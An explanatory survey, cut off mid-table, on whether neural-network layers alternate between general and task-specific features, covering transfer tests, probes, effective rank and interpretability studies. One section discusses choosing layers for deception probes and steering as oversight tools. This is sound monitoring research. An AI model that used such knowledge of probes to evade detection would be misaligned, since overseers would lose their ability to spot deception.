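# Do neural networks alternate between general and task-specific features across their layers?

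## What general, task-specific, clean and alternating mean for a layer

A neural network is a mathematical function made of steps called layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each category, and a language model turns text into a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers until the outputs are right often enough, but nobody specifies what the layers between input and output should compute. Researchers have found that early layers tend to compute things that are useful for many purposes, while the last layers compute things that suit the training task. It is less clear whether the change happens at one point or gradually, or whether general and task-specific layers alternate, as reports of repeated peaks in some large language models suggest.

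### Layers, activations and features

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number, so a thousand photographs become a cloud of a thousand points at each layer. Because networks differ in length, a layer's position can be given as its relative depth, a fraction that runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Layer 13 of a 26-layer network and layer 48 of a 96-layer network both have a relative depth of 0.5.

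A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. Sometimes a single neuron tracks the property, but often the feature is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. Some of the best-studied examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined its neurons one at a time and found edge and curve detectors in the early layers and detectors for floppy ears and wheels in later ones. One early family of neurons responds to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. As the image rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. Later features build on earlier ones. For example, a car detector uses the outputs of wheel and window detectors.

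The language example is Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. It is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a residual stream, a running vector for each token. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

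Information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer removes it. If a general feature appears at layer 5 and is hard to find at layer 20, the layers in between must have erased it, obscured it with other information or changed its form. InceptionV1 has no such stream, so each layer's output replaces the previous one's.

The residual stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would not change the model's behaviour. Single entries in the stream therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary counts as a feature.

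### General, clean and causal

A general layer has activations that are useful for many tasks or datasets, including ones the network wasn't trained on. A task-specific layer is useful for the training task but less useful for others. Both terms describe usefulness, which is easy to confuse with two other properties a feature may have.

A clean feature responds to one thing that a person can name. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the feature's values must correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The opposite is a mixed feature. A well-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these share some subtle visual quality and concluded that they do not, because the images that excite the neuron most contain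 whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A classifier can still separate the cats from the cars by combining 4e:55 with a few other neurons, so a layer full of mixed neurons may be general.

The other property is causal effect, meaning that changing the feature changes what the network does. Steering is adding a vector to a layer's activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that is clean but lacks the causal effect its name implies. The feature fires on the word "primary". Its input score, the share of its most strongly activating tokens that also appear among the twenty vocabulary items its direction points to, is 0.82. Its output score, which measures how much more probable those vocabulary items become when the researchers amplify the feature, is about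 0.000005. Steering with this feature at moderate strength did not bring the concept into the text, and at high strength the model's output broke down into repetitions of "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

A feature in layer 22 has the reverse profile, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it makes the model write fluent sentences about someone's hair. One could easily name this feature from the output it promotes, but not from the text that activates it.

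Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, examined 215 features of Gemma 2 2B for which they had well-supported descriptions of both the text that activates the feature and what the feature promotes. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features. Most of these pairs are related. For example, a feature that responds to tourism promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. A few have no visible connection, like the layer-0 feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The percentage depends on how strictly one judges a difference, since a lenient judge might count tourism and Malibu as the same topic, but a label based only on activating text is still a poor guide to what a feature will do.

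### Four measures

The most direct test of generality is transfer. Researchers take a network trained on task A, keep its first few layers fixed, train new layers on top for task B, and measure performance on B. They repeat this with more layers kept each time to find where the features stop being useful for B. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2014, the change from general to specific was spread over several layers.

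A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer, is a test that takes less computation. If *h* is the activation vector, the probe computes *Wh + b* and converts the result into probabilities. Training changes only *W* and *b*, not the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes at different depths of ResNet-50, another image classifier, and found that the error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers.

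The probes predicted the same categories that the network had been trained to predict, so that result doesn't show that deeper layers are better in general, as is sometimes assumed. Measuring generality requires probes with labels from other tasks. The falling error shows that a linear classifier can extract the category more easily from deeper layers. It doesn't show that those layers contain more information about the image, since no layer can add information about the category that was missing from its input.

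Transfer tests and linear probes can give different results for early layers because some features are useful only after further processing. An edge detector, for example, helps with almost any visual task, but only once later layers have combined many edges into shapes. It scores well on a transfer test, which supplies those later layers, and poorly on a linear probe, which doesn't. The same network could therefore show generality falling from the start under transfer but rising at first under probing, without the results contradicting each other.

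The remaining two measures need no labels, because they describe the shape of the cloud of points at a layer. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally. A common estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The second neighbour is often much further away than the first when the points vary in few directions, but the two distances become nearly equal as the number of directions grows.

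Effective rank is a global counterpart: the number of directions over which the variation of the whole cloud spreads. Put the activations in a table with one row per input. The singular values of the table, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the rows extend along successive perpendicular directions. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, follow a definition that Roy and Vetterli published in 2007:

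effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Three equal singular values give shares of one third each and an effective rank of exactly 3. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 1.89, because most of the variation lies along one direction. Effective rank and intrinsic dimension can differ a good deal. Points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because near any point the wire runs along a single direction, but the whole coil extends in three directions, so its effective rank can approach 3.

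Papers compute effective rank in different ways. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that one could square the singular values before taking the shares. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), a study of brain-connectivity data, in effect does this by using the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are proportional to squared singular values. For singular values of 8, 1 and 1, squaring lowers the effective rank from 1.89 to 1.17. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses the name "effective rank" for a different formula, the participation ratio, which gives 1.06.

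Squaring the singular values before computing effective rank can change which of two layers ranks higher. A layer with one singular value of 10 and twenty of 1 has an effective rank of 13.9 without squaring and 2.6 with it, while a layer with five equal singular values has an effective rank of 5 either way. A peak in one paper's curve may therefore be absent under another paper's convention.

Both shape measures can correlate with a layer's usefulness, but neither measures it directly. Batra and colleagues tested this on 383 combinations of text-encoding models, datasets and settings. Picking the layer with the highest effective rank beat always picking the last layer by 0.45 percentage points, while picking the best layer would have gained 3.00 points. So effective rank gives some information about which layer is useful, but a peak in it is weak evidence of a peak in generality.

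### Three possible shapes, and what counts as alternation

Generality could vary with depth in three main ways. The invented figures below show average probe accuracy, in percent, on tasks the network was not trained on.

| Relative depth | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 78 | 74 | 69 | 63 | 55 |
| Single hump | 60 | 70 | 78 | 71 | 58 |
| Repeated humps | 60 | 75 | 64 | 76 | 58 |

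Only the last row shows alternation. Alternation means that generality, on a single measure, rises, falls and rises again across depth by more than the noise.

Alternation has to be judged on one measure because different measures often peak in different places. If a network's effective rank peaks at relative depth 0.3 and its probe accuracy peaks at 0.7, each measure has only one peak. The readout, which is the method for reducing the activations of many tokens to a single vector, has to stay the same too. Batra and colleagues found that the best layer came early in 61.1% of runs when they averaged over all tokens, but late in 66.8% of runs when they used a special summary token that some models place at the start of the text. Pooling the two sets of results could produce two peaks even though each readout has one.

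The condition about noise is stricter than it may look, because noise alone can produce many peaks. A sequence of 26 random numbers, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, has eight interior peaks on average, since each of the 24 interior values has a one in three chance of exceeding both its neighbours. Real curves are smoother, but small reversals are common. In the ResNet-50 results, the probe error falls at every step except one, where it rises from 0.76 to 0.77, which is too small a change to count as alternation. A convincing second hump should reappear when researchers repeat the measurement with other data or another training run.

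Averaging across tasks can also mislead. Suppose half of the test tasks are easiest to read at relative depth 0.3 and the other half at 0.7. The average may then have two peaks, even though the layers at those depths are specialised for different tasks. Ruling this out requires looking at each task separately.

### Why the question matters for oversight

People who oversee an AI model can read its activations for signs of problems such as deception, or steer them to change its behaviour. Both require choosing a layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects one layer for detection and, by a separate test, a block of five neighbouring layers for steering. In the three models of *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), the layer where a probe reads a concept most accurately (the probe-best layer) differs from the layer where steering affects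 behaviour most (the steer-best layer).

Generality matters for this choice because a monitor has to work on out-of-distribution inputs, those from a different source than its training data. A probe for deception learns from examples researchers have collected, and the deception that matters may look different. A layer that serves many tasks seems more promising for such a probe than one that has narrowed to the training task, but this conjecture needs testing.

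A more ambitious reason to care comes from alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the idea that most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away. For example, predicting how a box of gas will affect its surroundings requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. Wentworth proposes that such compact summaries exist for most systems, that many kinds of learner converge on the same ones, and that these are roughly the concepts people already use. If he is right, a layer that holds these summaries should be both general and easy to understand, so finding the general layers would be a way to find the ones people can understand.

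The evidence for this is partial. Olah and colleagues make a related claim, which they call speculative, that similar features form across different models and tasks. Their best example is the curve detector, which they found in every non-trivial vision model they examined closely. But a curve is very different from a concept like deception. Sceptics also point out that human cultures divide up the world differently even though human brains are nearly alike. Defenders reply that each culture may select from a limited stock of natural concepts. The hypothesis is also about what learners represent, not where in a network they represent it, so linking natural concepts to general layers requires an extra assumption.

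Chris Olah drew a curve of interpretability against model strength that falls, rises and falls again. It resembles alternation, but it compares different models rather than the layers of one network, so it can't be used to predict whether layer 10 of a given network is easier to understand than layer 20. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) reports that very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused ones. Interpretability then improves up to about human-level performance, after which the concepts become increasingly alien. Olah's evidence for the improvement was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier.

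## 2014 to 2018: transfer tests in image classifiers

Image networks learn much the same features in their first layer whatever their training task. Some are Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to an edge at one angle, and others respond to blobs of colour. They appear both in networks that classify objects and in networks that learn from unlabelled images. Researchers who find anything else tend to suspect a bug or badly chosen settings. The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each category in its training set, so it is specific to those categories. The features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere between the first layer and the last. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tried to measure where this happens and whether it takes one layer or several.

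### One dataset split in two

The experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Yosinski and colleagues randomly split the categories into two halves, A and B, each with 500 categories and about 645,000 photographs. They trained one network on each half, using AlexNet's eight-layer design. The network trained on B correctly classified 62.5% of the photographs in the validation set, which is the baseline for the results that follow.

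For the transfer test, the researchers copied the first *n* layers of a trained network, kept them fixed, or frozen, and trained new, randomly initialized layers on top to classify B. The copied layers came from the network trained on A in the transfer networks and from the network trained on B in the controls, where the task therefore stayed the same. The researchers tried every *n* from 1 to 7. Each network took about nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor, so they had only a few results per layer.

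### Two reasons for losing accuracy

The control froze a network's lower layers and retrained its upper layers on the same task from a new random start. Accuracy matched the base network's with one or two frozen layers but fell short with three to six, and the shortfall was largest with four and five. Specialisation can't explain this, because the frozen features came from the same task. A good solution also existed, since the original upper layers had reached 62.5% accuracy with these same features, but retraining did not find that solution or another as good.

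Yosinski and colleagues attribute the shortfall to fragile co-adaptation. When all the layers train together, features on neighbouring layers adjust to each other in complicated ways, and the upper layers can't always restore that arrangement when they train alone. The researchers think performance recovers at layers 6 and 7, near the output, because only one or two layers are left to relearn.

The transfer networks lose accuracy for this reason too, and also because features learned on A may suit B less well. The control makes it possible to separate the two losses:

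loss from broken co-adaptation = base accuracy − control accuracy

loss from specificity = control accuracy − transfer accuracy

At layer 7, the transfer networks scored roughly 54.5%, about 8 percentage points below the base network's 62.5%. The control scored almost as high as the base, so almost the whole 8-point gap is between the transfer networks and the control. At layers 4 and 5, the control itself scored well below the base, and that drop accounts for most of the transfer networks' loss.

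| Frozen layers | Control (copied from B) | Transfer (copied from A) | Larger source of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | same as base, 62.5% | almost the same as base | almost no loss |
| 3 | below base | slightly below base | broken co-adaptation |
| 4–5 | furthest below base | clearly below base | broken co-adaptation |
| 6 | nearly back to base | clearly below base | specificity |
| 7 | nearly back to base | about 54.5% | specificity |

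The subtraction is valid only if the two losses are additive, so that retraining the upper layers is equally difficult whether they sit on A's features or B's. That is plausible for random halves of one dataset, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Later work suggests that the co-adaptation loss comes from the difficulty of retraining and that the features are not especially fragile. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) took two networks with the same design and training task, joined the first layers of one to the last layers of the other, and trained only a thin connecting layer. The combined network's error stayed close to that of the originals wherever the two were joined, so one network's later layers could use the other's middle features after a simple conversion. This evidence is indirect, because the networks were not the AlexNet copies of 2014.

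The control is important for any later claim of alternation. Its accuracy starts at the base level, dips in the middle of the network and almost recovers. Because the task is the same throughout, the whole dip comes from retraining. Without the control, someone who saw such a dip in transfer networks might conclude that the middle layers were task-specific and that the later ones had become general again.

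Yosinski and colleagues also ran both versions without freezing, letting the copied layers keep learning. The dip in the control disappeared, and the transfer networks outperformed the base by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 points when they kept at least five layers. Longer training doesn't explain most of this gain, because the transfer networks also beat the unfrozen control, which trained for equally long, by 1.4 points on average. Some benefit from A remained after 450,000 further training steps on B. The gain depended only slightly on the number of copied layers, so unfrozen networks are a poor way to locate the change from general to specific features.

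### Distant tasks and uneven transfer

Random halves of ImageNet are similar tasks. Each half contains six or seven kinds of cat, for example, so a cat detector learned on one half is likely to help with the other. Yosinski and colleagues also tested less similar tasks by putting 551 categories of man-made things in one set and 449 categories of natural things in the other. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 8 for the random split. They did not report a same-task control for the man-made and natural split, but in the random split the control's accuracy had almost recovered by layer 7, so most of the 25-point drop probably reflects task-specific features.

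The loss also began at an earlier layer. According to *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, only the first layer could stay frozen without harm between the man-made and natural halves, whereas two layers had transferred almost perfectly between random halves. Yosinski (2014), in a summary for users of the experiment's software, wrote that middle-layer features can transfer well to similar tasks and much worse to distant ones. *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) ordered 17 visual recognition tasks by their distance from the source task and found that performance was correlated with that distance. Whether a layer counts as general therefore depends on the tasks used to test it.

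Features transferred from a distant task still worked better than random ones. When Yosinski and colleagues froze layers with random weights, accuracy fell quickly over the first two layers and was close to chance from the third onwards. At least one of these networks failed to train at all, so the comparison may understate what random features can do.

The direction of transfer also matters. Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018), in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, trained 40-layer networks on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs of common objects in 10 and 100 categories, and SVHN, which contains house numbers photographed from the street. They then froze progressively more of each network and retrained the rest on another set. Features from either CIFAR set transferred with less loss of performance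 than features from SVHN.

Fayek and colleagues suggest that this is because object categories are more general than the digits 0 to 9. But house numbers may also be an easier target. SVHN supplied 598,388 training images, compared with 45,000 for each CIFAR set, so the retrained layers had much more data for learning to compensate for unsuitable features in the layers below. Freezing random layers for each target would have helped decide between these explanations. Fayek and colleagues also started the later layers from the copied weights instead of random ones. This should reduce the co-adaptation problem, but one can't tell by how much without a same-task control.

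Fayek and colleagues transferred features between two tasks, recognising speech sounds and recognising a speaker's emotion. In two network designs, features became gradually less transferable from the first layers to the last, apart from a few outliers. The general-to-specific order therefore also appears in networks trained on speech.

### A replication on differential equations

Image categories have no natural scale of similarity, so it is hard to measure how different two tasks are. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) avoided this problem in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* by using a family of physics problems that differ in one number, the horizontal position of a concentrated electric charge inside a square box with grounded walls. Each network had four hidden layers and learned to predict the electric potential at a point in the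 box from the point's two coordinates.

The study followed the 2014 protocol, with controls. The original network learned the potential for a charge at the centre, and the new one had to learn it for a charge 60% of the way to the wall. The study measured each layer's specificity by dividing the error of the frozen transfer network by the error of the frozen control, so a perfectly general layer would score 1. The first two layers scored about 5, which was within the spread of the results for a general layer. The fourth scored about 100,000. The third layer's score depended on the size of the network, falling from 64 with eight neurons per layer to 18 with sixteen. A layer's position alone therefore doesn't determine how general it is, even on the same pair of tasks.

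Magill and colleagues also found that layers go from general to specific, but they did not reproduce two other findings from 2014. They saw possible signs of co-adaptation only in their narrowest networks, mainly at layer 3, and unfreezing the copied layers did not improve performance over the control. Both effects seem to depend on the network and the task.

They also introduced a faster test. If a layer is general, networks trained on different tasks should learn similar versions of it. They measured this similarity with SVCCA, a method that finds the directions in which two layers' activations are most strongly correlated. Once the original networks were trained, the comparisons took about 15 minutes, whereas the transfer experiments took hundreds of hours. The two methods agreed on the main trends. In the first layer, the shared directions were easy to interpret. Two matched the input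 coordinates after a rotation, and the others picked out the corners, walls and centre of the box.

The number of significant dimensions in these networks rose almost linearly with depth while generality fell, which is another reason not to treat a dimension count as a measure of generality. The similarity test gave less regular results in very wide networks, where the second and third layers became more specific and the fourth somewhat more general. Magill and colleagues suspect that training stopped too early in those networks.

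### Linear probes

Linear probes are another way to compare a network's layers. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell almost steadily through the layers of ResNet-50, and the same pattern appeared in Inception v3, another image classifier. The probes in both networks predicted the training categories, so the results don't show whether the features became more or less general.

Some of their smaller experiments show how much probe results across layers can depend on factors other than what the layers have learned. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained. Random layers can make simple categories easier to separate, so a good probe score needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network.

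Another experiment used a 128-layer network with a connection that let the input bypass the first half. The network learned to classify digits, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers. Probe accuracy would therefore fall and later recover across the layers because half of them were idle, without any switch between general and specific features.

The choice of activations can also distort comparisons between layers. Most layers of Inception v3 have too many activations to probe in full, so Alain and Bengio fed each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations. That was a quarter of the activations in the smallest layers and about 0.2% in the largest.

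### The view in 2018 and its limits

By 2018 the usual view was that features become steadily less general and more task-specific from the first layer to the last. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*, later called this a consensus and tested it by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then on twelve other image datasets, including paintings, satellite images and ultrasound scans. For each layer, they divided the final weights' distance from random starting weights by the final weights' distance from the ImageNet weights. A high ratio means that ImageNet training had already brought the layer close to its final weights.

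The first layer never had the highest transferability value. Transferability declined with depth only after the first few layers, which Chen and colleagues explain by the sensitivity of early layers to local patterns that differ between types of image, such as photographs and ultrasound. But they measured how far weights move, and a layer's weights may move a long way even if its old features would have worked almost as well. The result is therefore compatible with the 2014 finding that the first layer can stay frozen without loss. At most, it shows that transferability rises once and then falls with depth, rather than falling steadily.

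A deeper limitation of the frozen-layer test is that it can hardly show alternation. A network with four frozen layers can compute anything it could with five, by setting its fifth layer to the same weights. So if training were perfect, accuracy on the training data could only stay level or fall as more layers were frozen, whatever the features were like. A rise has to come from easier retraining, as in the control, or from less overfitting when the new dataset is small. A linear probe's accuracy on new tasks can rise and fall repeatedly from layer to layer, because the probe can't compute what later layers compute.

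These experiments also did not test whether transferring late layers could hurt accuracy on a new task. This became important when *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting* (2023) found that transferring fewer layers can greatly improve accuracy. The earlier experiments also tested transfer at few depths. Yosinski and colleagues could freeze AlexNet at seven depths, and Magill and colleagues had four hidden layers to test. Fayek and colleagues had 40 layers but froze them in large blocks, at only four depths, so they would have missed a brief rise or fall in transferability within a block.

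## 2017 to 2026: which layers hold features people can name

Transfer experiments measure how useful a layer's features are. Researchers have tested separately whether people can name those features, first in image classifiers and later in language models. If layers alternated between clean and messy features, the share that people can name would rise and fall more than once with depth.

### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

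In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of neurons. They combined several image collections with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. The neurons they tested apply the same weights at every position in an image, so each neuron's activations form a map. The method marks the positions where the activation is among that neuron's highest 0.5%, and compares the marked area with the labelled area for each concept:

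IoU (intersection over union) = area both marked and labelled / area marked or labelled

Both areas are totals over the image set. A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if about 8% of each overlaps the other. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

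Bau and colleagues applied the method to the five convolutional layers of AlexNet. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. They also asked people to check names that human annotators had written in an earlier study for a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with a name that people accepted | Of these, share where people also accepted the automatic label |
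|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% |

The share of nameable neurons dips at layer 2 and then rises through the last layer. The 10-point dip could be chance, since its standard error is about 6 points if we treat the neurons as a random sample. The automatic labels do worst at layer 1 because the image set has few labels for simple patterns such as edges, so the method underestimates how interpretable early layers are.

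Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons match concepts better than other directions in the activations. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of the fifth layer, which replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotated layer is still as useful as the original, because later layers can reverse the rotation. A layer's neurons can therefore match far fewer concepts without any change in how general the layer is.

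Training can have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations to make training easier, greatly reduced the number of detectors in the fifth layer, although the network's accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its activations freely as it learns.

### Inspecting InceptionV1 by hand

A fixed list of concepts can also produce wrong names. One early neuron in InceptionV1 best matches the label "cat" but appears to detect whiskers that point left. In 2020, Chris Olah's group inspected the network's neurons without such a list. They looked at the photographs that activate a neuron most, synthetic images optimised to activate it, and its connections to neighbouring layers. They then sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families.

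| Layer | Typical families |
|---|---|
| 1 | edges at one angle, colour contrasts |
| 2 | edges regardless of exact position or which side is dark |
| 3 | lines (about a quarter of the neurons), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 | curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| 5 | boundaries between objects, spirals, fur, simple heads |

InceptionV1's first layer is less clean than the first layers of other image classifiers, with imperfect edge and colour detectors that the group calls messy. They think the training signal probably reached this layer only weakly, though they can't confirm it. The signal starts at the output and travels backwards through every other layer, and InceptionV1 is older than batch normalisation and other techniques that help the signal reach the first layer.

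Parts of the fifth layer are hard to describe for a different reason. Many of its neurons respond to patterns that are too complex to describe as a shape or texture but are not yet specific to an object. Some seem to be developing into detectors for an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, the group understood about 850 neurons there and 2,150 of the other 9,000, or 24%. This gap probably exaggerates how much cleaner the early neurons are. The group started with early vision partly because it is easier to study, and they spent anywhere from a few minutes on a neuron to long enough to write a whole article about it.

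### Mixed neurons and superposition

A common explanation for mixed neurons, such as the cat and car neuron 4e:55, is superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents a cat as the activations (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and a horse as (0.7, 0.7). Both neurons are mixed, since one responds to cats and horses and the other to cars and horses. A later layer can still detect horses. If it multiplies each activation by 0.7 and adds the results, it gets about 1 for a horse and 0.7 for a cat or a car, so a threshold of 0.85 separates them. An image with both a cat and a car would give 1.4 and be mistaken for a horse, so superposition works best when few features are present at once.

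A layer whose individual neurons are hard to interpret may still have other directions that are easy to interpret. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found such directions in an early layer of ResNet-50. They grouped the layer's activations into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. They then used an automatic measure of visual similarity to score each neuron and direction by how alike the five images that activated it most were. The directions scored higher than the neurons, even when they were built only from the more interpretable half of the neurons, so superposition, or something like it, also occurs among neurons that look easy to interpret.

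How mixed the neurons are also depends on the network's design. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only its strongest neuron activations and sets the rest to zero. Its neurons scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test where guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well scored 0.605, and widening that model to match the sparse one raised the score only to 0.667.

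### Tests with people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people can predict what excites a neuron. For each of 767 neurons in nine image models, participants saw nine images that excite it strongly and nine that excite it least, then chose which of two new images would excite it more. They chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In most models, a layer's relative depth did little to predict how easy its neurons were to interpret. The exceptions were two versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, where later layers were easier to interpret than early ones.

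These results can't rule out alternation. Zimmermann and colleagues used a rank correlation, which detects a steady rise or fall with depth but can be close to zero when scores rise and fall repeatedly. They also tested only about 84 neurons per model. In ResNet-50 this was about two neurons per sampled layer, which is too few to distinguish a peak from noise.

In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used a similar task to test whether directions are easier for people to interpret than neurons. They recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks. For each of 80 neurons in ResNet-50, they took the 300 images that activate it most and looked for ten directions that could together reproduce the layer's activations. Their method allows only positive combinations, so each direction tends to use relatively few neurons.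 They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

| Experiment | Correct for directions | Correct for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Contrast images from similar categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Photographs combined with synthetic images | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The directions did better than the neurons in all three experiments, and their advantage was largest in the deepest layers. The fitted slopes imply that accuracy rose with depth for the directions but stayed roughly flat for the neurons. Removing a direction also lowered the network's score for an image's category more than removing a neuron did, except in the first of the network's four blocks.

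One weakness of this task is that people can solve it by elimination. If the images that excite a neuron least all show monkeys and one of the two new images does too, the other is probably the right answer, whatever the neuron detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect by replacing the images that excite each neuron most with images from the middle of its range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

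The score people can reach without understanding a neuron therefore differs between models, and it may also differ between layers. Late neurons often respond to a single category, which makes it easier to answer by elimination. In the 2024 experiments, accuracy for neurons in the last block fell sharply when the contrast images came from similar categories, although the overall difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. Scores could rise towards the output partly because the test gets easier.

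The 2026 study used two tasks that participants could not answer by ruling out options. After seeing what activates a feature, they either clicked where it would respond in a new image or described it in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the six models were supervised, meaning they learned from labelled categories. The other four were newer foundation models, which train on broad data and serve many purposes.

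| Model | Training | Clicking score (chance = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 80.3 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 |

People's descriptions also matched the images less well for the foundation models, and different people agreed less about what a feature was. The models designed for the widest range of tasks therefore had the features that people understood least. This is evidence against the assumption that general features are clean, which one might draw from the natural abstraction hypothesis. The best predictor of a model's score was how concentrated its features were in one part of the image (rank correlation 0.91). Performance on three visual tasks did not predict the score, though a comparison of six models would detect only a strong relationship.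 Colin and colleagues tested only the final representation of each model, so they provide no evidence about which layers are cleanest.

### Scores by layer in language models

Language-model studies mostly score the features of sparse autoencoders. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, tested layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They used 5,000 pairs of stories that describe a subject in opposite ways, such as a very powerful computer and a useless one. If V₁ and V₂ are the average feature activations for the two stories, the score is:

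max |V₁ − V₂| + max |V₁ + V₂ − average over all pairs| − 0.25 × sparsity

The first term is large if some feature separates the two stories, and the second is large if some feature responds unusually to the subject. The third is a penalty that depends on how many features are active at once. Layers 10 and 15, at relative depths of about 0.4 and 0.6, scored highest.

This is weak evidence that the middle layers are cleanest overall. The measure takes two maxima, so one or two features out of 16,000 determine most of the score for a story pair. The stories differ in meaning, so features for punctuation or word endings have little effect on the score even if they are clean. The scores may also reflect the size of the activations. Gulko and colleagues describe a normalisation step that should keep values between 0 and 1, but their worked example has scores of 109 and 196. They found that the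 measure ranked 77% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order as an older benchmark. But the autoencoders in their comparisons of design and size all came from layer 12, so this agreement doesn't show that scores are comparable between layers.

Liu and colleagues found a different pattern in the same model. They had a language-model agent describe 250 features, 50 from each of five layers, and test and revise each description for up to ten rounds. To test a description of a feature's inputs, the agent wrote sentences that should activate the feature and similar ones that shouldn't. To test a description of a feature's effects, the agent amplified the feature and checked whether the description covered the words that became more likely, with a penalty for covering words that became less likely.

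| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Predicting inputs, after revision | Describing effects, first attempt | Describing effects, after revision | Features that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 84% |
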